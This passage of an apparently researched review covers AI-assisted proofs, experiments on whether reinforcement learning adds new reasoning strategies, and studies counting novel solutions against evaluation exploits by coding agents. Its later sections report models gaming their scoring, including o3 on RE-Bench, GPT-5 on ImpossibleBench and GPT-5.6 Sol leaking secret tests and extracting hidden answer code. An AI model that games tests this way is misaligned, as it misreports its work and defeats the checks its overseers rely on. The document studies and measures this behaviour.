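### Understanding and simplifying the proofs

Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why something is true, but a correct proof can fail to do that. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and another Fields medallist, says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Gómez-Serrano, who had worked on the AlphaEvolve trial, says the paper "is not written for humans", but he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

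Another of the October manuscripts, which claims to prove that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist, has already been through that process. These zeros are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of certain functions and would disrupt the pattern of the prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that within weeks mathematicians were posting simpler and simpler proofs. Ben Green of Oxford reached one through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model and claimed "no human originality" for it. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened a version to three pages, also with the help of AI.

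Bryce Kerr, who produced another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. People are using the same kind of system to find a proof and to explain it. The explanation could be wrong, but a three-page proof is short enough for a person to check.

Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told the magazine that he and others had spent decades trying to prove this result. This is strong evidence that people would not have found a proof within a realistic time. But the final argument uses fairly elementary methods and fits on three pages, which just as clearly suggests that people could have conceived it.

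The hardest test so far is Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note. At one line a second for eight hours a day, reading it would take about 590 days. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof.

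Alpöge chose the general approach, but Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes him as saying that Anthropic's Claude model then "far outpaced" him. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them might make no sense. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that Maynard was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and that nobody yet fully understood it.

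Of all the cases, this comes closest to a solution that people can't grasp, but it is far too early to call it one. Much of the code probably spells out steps that a mathematician would skip, and people have had only weeks to study it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed that day's results by how "digested" they were. The first was the blowup for the Euler equations without an outside force, for which Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had already written a human-readable proof.

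## Experiments on whether training adds new strategies

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the language models behind these proofs had learned from people before reinforcement learning began, so it is hard to tell where their strategies came from. When reinforcement learning makes such a model better at mathematics, the training may have added strategies the base model lacked, or it may only have made the base model's rare strategies more common.

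Researchers usually study this question using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests if the answer is code. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

### How rare strategies look absent

The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

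pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@128 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 12% | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

If the model produces a solution once in a thousand attempts, about 64 percent of batches of 1,024 attempts will contain it. A solution produced once in a million attempts will appear in only about 0.1 percent of batches, so an experimenter who draws a single batch will almost certainly miss it.

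A batch of samples with no successes gives only an upper limit on the success rate. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the limit is 2.3 percent after 128 failures and 0.3 percent after 1,024. Researchers who write that a strategy was "not in" the base model can therefore show, at most, that it was too rare to appear in their samples.

### Ahead on one attempt, behind on many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the models were from the Qwen2.5 family and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and mathematical problems with pictures.

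The trained models did better than the base models on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

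*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a paper from 2026, explains how both can happen at once. It suggests that training pushes the success rate on some problems towards certainty and lowers it on others. Two invented problems are enough to show the effect:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
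| Trained model | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Lucky guesses could also help a model that gets hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues used the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64 percent chance of hitting the right one. They therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In an easier set of problems, the base model had at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 hardest it had solved. The programming results are similar, and it is very hard to pass a suite of software tests by guessing.

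They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models and limited by them. The base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. It also gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, but that test covered only two problems and averaged over the tokens in each answer. A high average shows that the individual steps were likely under the base model, but not that the base model would have put them together.

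Yue and colleagues left open the possibility that reinforcement learning could do better. They suspected that current methods explore too little and that models need to interact with an environment over many turns.

### Similar gains without training

If training mostly makes already likely answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve much the same result. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this on three small models. The method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, then rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent. For example, if three answers have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, squaring and rescaling gives about 78, 20 and 2 percent.

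A language model can produce far too many answers to list, so the program approximates this. It picks a random point in an answer, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities under the base model. It repeats these steps many times, without being told whether any answer is correct.

Sampling without additional training nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and sometimes beat it on programming tasks, which differed from the mathematics problems used in the reinforcement learning. The samples were also more varied. Since no additional training could have supplied new strategies, this is good evidence that much of the usual improvement from reinforcement learning doesn't require them. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning never adds any.

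This sharpening helps only when the base model already tends to assign higher probability to correct answers. In the example, it cut the probability of the least likely answer from 10 percent to 2 percent, which is a drawback when searching for unusual solutions.

### Longer training and closer measurement

The best-known early counterexample is ProRL (2025), in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual and reported that this extended the range of problems it could solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL's gains on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model had performed poorly.

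The same model did less well in a later test on mathematics. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) gave it 1,060 competition problems and found it 11.4 percentage points ahead of its base model with one attempt per problem but 2.1 points behind with 128 attempts. This result and the earlier one can both be right, because training may widen the range of problems a model can solve in one area and narrow it in another.

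Yang mainly wanted to check whether the crossings that others had reported were real. He retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with limits of roughly 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Most of the curves crossed on the graph, but only one of the nine pairs narrowly passed a statistical test for both an early lead and a later deficit. That pair no longer passed once Yang corrected for the number of tests. However, many of the tests had little statistical power. For the ProRL model at 16,000 tokens, Yang estimated only a 21 percent chance of detecting a deficit as large as his data suggested. The retest therefore shows that the earlier evidence was less certain than it looked, but it doesn't show that the crossings weren't real.

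Low token limits made the base model look less capable than it was, because an answer that runs out of space counts as wrong and base models often write longer answers. At about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 31 percent of its attempts, and the version trained from it did so in 12 percent. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves did not cross at that limit, may have crossed at 16,000 tokens, and clearly crossed at 32,000.

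Base models often overtake their trained versions as the number of attempts grows, but not always. On the 1,060 competition problems with 32,000 tokens, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model as attempts increased. Two trained models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss, and one of them stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 128.

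Yang also looked at individual problems. The ProRL model's base had solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Across the models he examined, hard problems became easier on average. The losses came from 2 to 3 percent of the problems the base model could solve. On these, the trained model gave the same wrong answer almost every time, and it usually still failed when given the beginning of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens long.

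### A puzzle the base model never solved

A common form of reinforcement learning scores each attempt at a problem against the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, it gets a weight of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

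Problems the model can already solve pose a difficulty too. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that these include any problem the model has solved at least once, so more practice on such a problem can't add it to the set the model can solve. Ordinary training can therefore expand that set only if what the model learns from some problems carries over to others.

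Sun and colleagues tried to get around this problem with a set of synthetic programming tasks called DELTA. One group of tasks adapts *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for it, so no model could have seen the language in training. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the program must accept a tape only if it contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

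The base model, with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. When the researchers rewarded only complete solutions, it learned nothing. They then trained it in two stages:

1. **Partial credit.** The reward was the share of test cases a program passed, so a program that passed seven tests out of ten earned 0.7. The model improved for about 100 training steps and then stalled, still solving almost no puzzle completely.
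2. **Full solutions only.** From that point, a program earned a reward only if it passed every test. For about 450 steps the model succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. Then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent.

The model needed both stages. Partial credit scores some failed programs higher than others, so the model can learn from them until it occasionally produces a complete solution. The strict reward then reinforces those rare successes and gives no reward to a program that passes only nine tests out of ten. This removes the risk that the model keeps collecting partial credit without solving the task, as the brick-stacking robot did when it was rewarded for grasping and never stacked.

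This is the best evidence in this section that reinforcement learning can do more than refine existing skills. The test set had 100 puzzles, so the base model failed at least 12,800 times in a row. If the puzzles were equally hard for it, its success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. It might still have solved one in a million attempts, in which case training made a very rare strategy common. But for anyone with a realistic computing budget, a solution that goes from less than 1 in 4,000 to near certainty is effectively new.

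The method failed on a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles, where partial credit never led to a complete solution. Practice on related pattern-matching puzzles could replace the partial-credit stage, but practice on equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as numbers could not. People had supplied the test cases and chosen the order of training, so human prior knowledge was still important to the results.

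Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Afterwards it could often combine skills it had practised separately, and its success rate on some combinations rose from almost zero to between 60 and 70 percent. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different approach, such as finding starting positions that make a ball repeat its path exactly. They classify these failed tests as transformative, one of Boden's types of creativity.

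### With and without a teacher

Puzzles in an invented language are an unusual case. To measure how often training makes ordinary problems solvable, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, collected 181 school-level competition problems that at least one of the models they tested had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. They then gave each trained model the problems its base model had failed and counted how many it solved in the same number of attempts.

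Some of the models had learned by reinforcement learning. Others had learned by distillation, which means imitating worked solutions from a stronger model.

| Trained model | Method | Unsolved by base model | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| ProRL, first version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| ProRL, second version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (10%) |
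| Skywork-OR1 | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't like-for-like, because the models had different starting points and training. Still, Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts they allowed. In Yang's experiments, four models trained by reinforcement learning fell behind their base model after about 200 attempts, while one trained on worked solutions stayed ahead up to 4,096.

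Some of the small gains in the table, 5 to 10 percent, could be luck. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 36 percent chance of ending up on the unsolved list. The same model, with no further training, would then have a 64 percent chance of solving it in a fresh batch. Running a second batch from each base model would show how much of the gain is luck.

Faulty checking can also make it look as if a model didn't find a solution when it did. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found seven ways in which common answer-checking programs reject correct work. For instance, some programs read the first answer a model gives and ignore its later correction. The researchers designed their own checks to avoid these errors.

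Models may not need a full set of worked solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a small number of solutions to problems at the edge of their ability. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. The researchers trained the student model on the solutions, then resumed ordinary reinforcement learning.

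Across three sets of test problems, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points on average over the base models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, there were 538 cases in which a base model had failed a test problem 256 times, and the new training opened up 226 of them. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, which means that 38 problems had moved the other way. (These counts may be unreliable, because for one base model the paper's percentages imply 53 unsolved problems and its count gives 86.)

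The fall in the total is harder to attribute to luck, which should move about as many problems in each direction. But the base models solved almost none of the AIME problems on a single attempt, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer properly. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the reinforcement learning that followed, so the model may have learned the missing strategies from the teacher rather than found them by its own search.

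### New to a model, new to people

These experiments are good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning on small models mostly strengthens strategies the models already have, and that it can sometimes add new ones when partial credit or a teacher helps it get started. They are weaker evidence about the systems behind the recent mathematical proofs, because the largest model tested has 32 billion parameters and each attempt is a single answer of at most about 32,000 tokens. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem at vastly greater length, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison there without access to both the model and the base model it was trained from.

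The experiments also can't show that a strategy is new to people. The mathematics problems have known answers, which the evaluator needs for comparison, and people devised the factory puzzles. Even the 41 *MATH-Beyond* problems that no base model solved were only moderately hard for humans, with a top difficulty rating of 6.5 out of 10, so a program that learns to solve them has only matched a good school pupil.

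A strategy already present in the base model may still be new to people, because the model can combine ideas from its training data in ways that nobody has written down. Suppose a base model had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the argument that disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, and training raised that to one in a thousand. By the standards of this debate, the training would only have made a rare strategy more common, but the disproof would still have been new to every mathematician.

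## Counts of novel solutions and exploits in agents' work

Several teams have given AI agents a fixed list of tasks and sorted the results, including the dull ones. This lets them measure how often novel solutions and exploits occur, which case reports can't do. An agent here is a language model that can write and run programs, look at what happens and try again. When it works towards a score, it is carrying out a search.

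### 252 solutions to engineering tasks

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven models 36 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a text search program or teaching an image generator to draw in a certain style. Each task started from a program that worked but was deliberately poor. An automatic evaluator scored the final version from 0 to 1, relative to the starting program and an expert's solution. The agents had 2 to 12 hours per task. Each model tried each task three times, and Li and colleagues analysed the best attempt, which gave them 252 solutions.

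Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the solutions into eight categories using the task description, the agent's code changes and the agent's notes on its experiments. A solution counted as novel only if a competent specialist would not recognise its core idea as a known technique for that task. A faster version of a textbook method didn't qualify, and neither did a combination of twelve textbook methods. The researchers then reviewed every solution labelled novel and kept the label only if the core idea clearly went beyond established approaches.

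| Category | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Several known techniques stacked together | 111 | 44.0% |
| Exploits of the evaluation | 16 | 6.3% |
| Novel approaches | 3 | 1.2% |
| Five other categories | 122 | 48.4% |

The five other categories cover, for example, solutions that only adjusted settings and those that replaced a slow method with a standard fast one.

GLM-5.2 produced one of the three novel solutions, a circuit that compares numbers without spare bits for intermediate results. Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the picture was moving, shifting the last frame to match and correcting the remaining errors. LongCat-2.0, which had to ruin an image classifier's accuracy by changing as few bits as possible, found a few bits on which the whole network depends. All three used familiar components in ways that standard approaches to the task don't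 suggest. None came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the two models with the highest best-of-three scores.

### How far to trust the counts

Exploits outnumbered novel approaches by more than five to one, but the labelling was stricter for novelty. Li and colleagues instructed Claude to choose an ordinary category whenever it was unsure about novelty, and their review could only remove novel labels, not add ones Claude had missed. They describe no such review for exploits. They also define exploits broadly, including programs that specialise in one fixed workload instead of solving the general problem. Engineers do something similar, often for good reasons, when they tune a program to the data it will process.

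Half of the exploits came from GPT-5.5, which exploited the evaluation in 8 of its 36 solutions (22 percent). The other six models did so in 8 of 216 (3.7 percent). Only three of the 252 solutions were novel, too few to estimate the rate of novelty precisely. If the solutions were independent draws, the data would fit any true rate from about 0.2 to 3.4 percent.

Keeping the best of three attempts probably raised the share of exploits, because a successful exploit often gets a very high score. If an exploit always outscored an honest attempt, an agent that exploited the evaluator in just over 2 percent of its attempts would have an exploit as its best result about 6.3 percent of the time. The share of novel approaches would see the same increase only if they also outscored ordinary ones.

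The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion about novelty to the improvement of AI models and computer systems. Many such tasks already have a good method, so it is sensible for an agent to find and apply it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, tested AlphaEvolve on open mathematical problems on which people had already tried the known methods, and it improved on the best known result for about 20 percent of them. We would also need a human rate for comparison. Engineers who want to speed up a text search usually build a standard index too, and few of their solutions would count as novel by this test.

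In another experiment, agents wrote down lessons from one task and used them on the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a shortcut as a general lesson and applied it to a task about speeding up a calculation. Its best score rose by 0.62 on the scale from 0 to 1, though the calculation ran no faster. The danger of a search that learns from its own successes is that it can carry an exploit from one problem to another.

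### Distance from human competition entries

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that an agent can be more novel than medal-winning people. They used ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. Entrants often publish their programs as notebooks, and each competition had between 877 and 3,747 of them, which makes for an unusually well-defined reference set.

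To score an agent's solution, a program finds the published notebooks most similar to it. GPT-5 then compares the solution with those notebooks on six points, including how it breaks down the problem, its core algorithm and how it represents the data. A difference counts only if the solution differs from every retrieved notebook. The score runs from 0, for a variant of a human solution, to 4, for a completely different way of solving the problem. A solution that departs from all the notebooks in one major respect gets a 2.

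| Solutions | Average novelty, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-32B, in two agent programs | 0.84 and 0.80 |
| People, gold-medal standard | 0.74 |
| People, silver-medal standard | 0.52 |
| People, bronze-medal standard | 0.29 |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 |

GPT-5's solutions were nearly twice as novel as solutions of gold-medal standard, and their average novelty was higher in nine of the ten competitions. But only 17 of its 80 runs (21 percent) met the standard for any medal.

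The human scores come from notebooks published after the competition closed, not from the winners' original work during it. The people who wrote them could study everyone else's ideas, and many were probably refining approaches that had already won. The human averages also include only notebooks good enough for a medal, while GPT-5's average includes every solution that produced a valid score. A solution can more easily differ from the rest if it doesn't have to be good, so a fairer comparison would use only GPT-5's medal-standard solutions.

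Bhushan and colleagues also compared each agent's solution with all the notebooks, but each person's notebook only with earlier ones. To count as novel, an agent's solution therefore had to differ from more human work, so this difference can't explain GPT-5's lead.

The last row of the table is a control. To see how high irrelevant solutions could score for novelty, Bhushan and colleagues scored agents' solutions to one competition against the notebooks for another, which involved a different kind of data. GPT-5's real solutions scored well below the control's 2.39, so the researchers concluded that its novelty was not just irrelevance. That is reasonable, but the control also shows that the most "novel" solutions on this scale are useless for the task.

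It is also unclear how well the scale matches human judgement. Three people rated 300 solutions for novelty, and GPT-5's ratings correlated well with theirs, at 0.73. But the raters were judging how much each solution differed from the agent's own earlier attempts, which Boden calls P-creativity. The scores in the table are for H-creativity, which people did not check in the same way.

### Novelty and better results

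Bhushan and colleagues measure a solution's impact as

impact = (score − baseline) / (best human score − baseline).

If the baseline is 60 percent accuracy and the best human entry reached 90 percent, a solution with 81 percent accuracy has an impact of 0.7.

They then tested whether an agent's results improved more when its next attempt differed more from its earlier ones. The correlation was −0.02 for GPT-5, 0.06 and −0.03 for Qwen3-32B in the two agent programs, and −0.11 for people. These figures again concern novelty within a run, so they don't show whether solutions unlike any human entry do better or worse. Among the medal-standard notebooks, those with better medals differed more, on average, from earlier human work.

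Bhushan and colleagues examined 92 solutions that were in the top fifth for historical novelty and the bottom fifth for impact. In 80 cases the agent kept refining the same approach, and the median change in impact was zero. In the other 12 it switched to a different approach and gained slightly. In one run on photographs of diseased cassava leaves, GPT-5 reached the maximum novelty score on its fourth attempt, then kept refining that approach while its accuracy stayed the same.

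These cases suggest that agents are bad at recognising dead ends. The researchers chose the cases for their poor results, so they can't show that novel solutions usually lead to dead ends. Most of the cases are probably neither discoveries nor exploits, since a solution can be new and legitimate but still not very good.

### Why the two studies disagree

Suppose every notebook in the leaf competition uses a neural network, but an agent instead measures the colours in each photograph and feeds the numbers to a set of decision trees. This solution would score at least a 2 under Bhushan and colleagues' method, because it represents the data differently from all the notebooks. It wouldn't be novel by Li and colleagues' standard, because colour measurements and decision trees are both textbook techniques and a specialist would immediately recognise the combination. The competitors may have known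 about it and rejected it because neural networks work better on photographs.

So GPT-5's entries can be further from human entries than most people's are, while agents hardly ever produce a new core idea. Distance from a reference set shows that people didn't publish something similar for that problem, but not why they didn't. Li and colleagues' judges come closer to addressing that question because they assess whether specialists already know the idea, but the result depends on the judge's knowledge and its threshold for calling an idea new.

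Neither method shows that an idea is new to everyone. Kaggle notebooks are a small part of what people have written about machine learning, as Bhushan and colleagues acknowledge. Li and colleagues' instructions count a technique as novel if it comes from another field and isn't standard for the task, so people in that field may have used it for decades. The studies also used different models and tasks, and an average score can't be converted into a share of solutions. Applying both methods to the same solutions would help.

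### Research ideas before and after testing

For an earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a team at Stanford University recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds programs for working with human language. These experts wrote research ideas and reviewed both human and machine ideas without knowing which were which. On average, they judged the machine's ideas more novel than the human ones, a difference that was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. They also judged the machine's ideas slightly less feasible.

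The reviewers read proposals, so they were judging whether an idea sounded new, not whether it worked. The Stanford team recognised that even experts find novelty hard to judge and proposed a follow-up study in which researchers would carry out the ideas. Bhushan and colleagues cite that study, published in 2025 by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang, as evidence that an idea's novelty is a poor guide to how well it works when tested. Both experiments predate the models that disproved Erdős's conjecture, so they are better evidence about how to measure novelty than about what current systems can do.

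### Hiding part of the task

If agents use familiar methods because the task reminds them of those methods, telling them less about the task might lead them to try others. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, using five models and 12 tasks from biology, spacecraft navigation, machine learning and neuroscience. Their method is named after the psychologist Donald Campbell's theory that people make discoveries by generating ideas without knowing which will succeed, then keeping the promising ones.

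A model first proposes an idea after reading only a vague summary of the task. It can search the scientific literature, and it names a paper that supports the idea. Afterwards it reads the full task and writes the program. Xu and colleagues define

creativity = originality × utility × non-obviousness.

Utility is the program's improvement over a baseline, divided by the best improvement any candidate achieved in the experiments. A language model rates non-obviousness by judging how little reason there was to expect the idea to work. Originality depends on how often the same model proposes the same idea. Each model made 112 proposals for a task, and if g of them express the same idea, each of those g proposals has an originality of 1 − log g / log 112. An idea that appears once scores 1, one that appears eight times scores 0.56, and one that appears in every proposal scores 0.

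With the same instructions, models that saw the vague summary did better on all these measures than models that saw the full description:

| | Vague summary | Full description |
|---|---|---|
| Originality, average | 0.955 | 0.926 |
| Non-obviousness, average | 0.713 | 0.609 |
| Utility, top 1% of proposals | 0.571 | 0.524 |
| Creativity, top 1% of proposals | 0.530 | 0.462 |

The clearest difference is in non-obviousness. The gap in utility is about the size of the uncertainty in each figure, so the safest reading is that the vague summary made the ideas less predictable without making the best ones worse. Five researchers with doctoral-level training also rated 150 successful proposals without knowing which method had produced them. They gave this method's ideas an average of 3.64 out of 5 for non-obviousness, against 2.97 for ideas from a method that asks for analogies with other fields.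 These ratings support the method as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of hiding information, because the two methods also used different instructions.

Vague summaries also produce many bad ideas, and testing them all would take a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues trained another model on about 40,000 earlier proposals and their scores to predict which new ones were worth testing. Using it to discard half of the candidates kept 82 percent of the most useful 5 percent, while random selection would have kept half of them. Adding both stages to an existing discovery system improved the final score on all five tasks they tried. One of the winning programs detects anomalies in data with a method adapted from the physics of superconductors. It scored 0.679, compared with 0.629 for the original system and 0.491 for the best established method.

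These results fit the argument that a human prior, in this case just a full description of the problem, can keep a search away from good solutions. But the experiment defines originality as being rare among a model's own proposals, so a solution can count as original even if people had the idea first. The utility scores also come from each task's evaluator, so an exploit would count as useful, and a model trained on those scores could learn to favour exploits.

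### How often models exploit the scoring

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models can work on long tasks without help, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how often OpenAI's o3 model tried to exploit the scoring. On HCAST, a large collection of mostly software tasks, o3 did so in 0.7 percent of runs. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or roughly 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did so in every run.

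METR suggests this happened because the model could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. The tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. So the same model can look almost entirely honest or quite unreliable, depending on the test.

These rates count attempts, many of which failed, and they may be too low. METR looked for suspicious runs in two ways, by checking for unusually high scores and by having another model read the agent's work. On runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first method found three real cases and the second found four, including two that the first had also found. If the two methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found between them. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small.

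Misunderstanding the goal doesn't explain all of o3's behaviour. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans to exploit the scoring was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. Telling it to solve the task as intended made almost no difference. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more money by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who did anything similar.

In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project organised by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated part of this work. The model exploited the task in 10 of 10 runs, but in only 3 of 10 after the participant added a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification. The sample is very small, and a language model judged which runs counted as exploits, but the result suggests that some warnings work better than others.

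### Tasks with no valid solution

Telling exploits from ordinary successes takes judgement. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the need for it by using tasks that an honest agent must fail. The researchers took programming problems with written specifications and changed the tests to contradict the specifications. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different answers for the same input. The researchers told the models to follow the specification, so any program that passes all the tests has violated it.

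GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults that often involve several files. It passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which consists of short, self-contained problems.

Small changes to the conditions had large effects:

| Model and tasks | Change | Rate before | Rate after |
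|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, conflicting LiveCodeBench | Strict instructions to stop and report faulty tests | 92% | 1% |
| o3, conflicting LiveCodeBench | The same instructions | over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | A way to hand the task back to a person | 54% | 9% |
| o3, conflicting SWE-bench | The same option | 49% | 12% |

The option to hand back the task helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut the exploit rate to nearly zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable problems. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit several times and told them which tests had failed, the average pass rate on solvable SWE-bench tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent, but the exploit rate on the conflicting tasks also rose, from 33 to 38 percent.

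Zhong and colleagues also checked how well language models detect exploits. The models caught 86 to 89 percent of them on the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. Li and colleagues' count of 16 exploits could therefore be too low, because it relied on a language model reading long and complicated work. Their model was newer and had detailed instructions, so it may have done better. If it missed half of the exploits, the true number would be 32, or about 13 percent of the solutions.

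o3 and GPT-5 are models from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Li and colleagues ran their tests in June and July 2026, and GPT-5.5's rate of 22 percent shows that the problem had not gone away by then.

### Are surprising successes mostly exploits?

GPT-5's 76 percent doesn't mean that three quarters of its successes are exploits. On an impossible task every success is an exploit, however rarely the model cheats. To estimate the share among ordinary successes, one also needs to know how often the model can solve the task properly. Suppose an agent always tries to solve a task honestly first and then successfully exploits half of the tasks it can't solve:

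| 100 tasks | Solved properly | Passed by an exploit | Exploits among all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 10 | 11% |
| Hard | 10 | 45 | 82% |
| Impossible | 0 | 50 | 100% |

The agent behaves the same way throughout, but as problems get harder, exploits go from a small minority of its successes to all of them. This supports the sceptic's view, because the problems people have failed to solve are mostly hard, and new solutions to those would be the most valuable.

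About 92 percent of the solutions were neither exploits nor novel, and most of the agents' gains came from competent use of known techniques. On Li and colleagues' evidence, then, the view that agents succeed mostly through exploitation is wrong for their work as a whole. It fits better for the 19 solutions that departed from standard methods, since 16 of them were exploits, or 8 of 11 if GPT-5.5 is excluded. On tasks like these, when an agent gets a high score in a way no engineer would have tried, it is reasonable to suspect an exploit first.

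That advice doesn't apply to proofs that a computer has checked, because the middle column of the table is empty as long as the formal statement is the intended one. With weaker evaluators, it helps to let agents admit failure. If the agent in the table exploited only a tenth of the tasks it couldn't solve, which is close to GPT-5's rate when it could hand a task back, exploits would make up 9 of its 19 passes on the hard tasks instead of 45 of 55.

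## How to judge capability when a result is unexpected

In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The same set of attempts gave an estimate of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending only on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

### Three estimates for one model

METR tests a model on tasks of many lengths and works out its 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a horizon of 11 hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take that person 11 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

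METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

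| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
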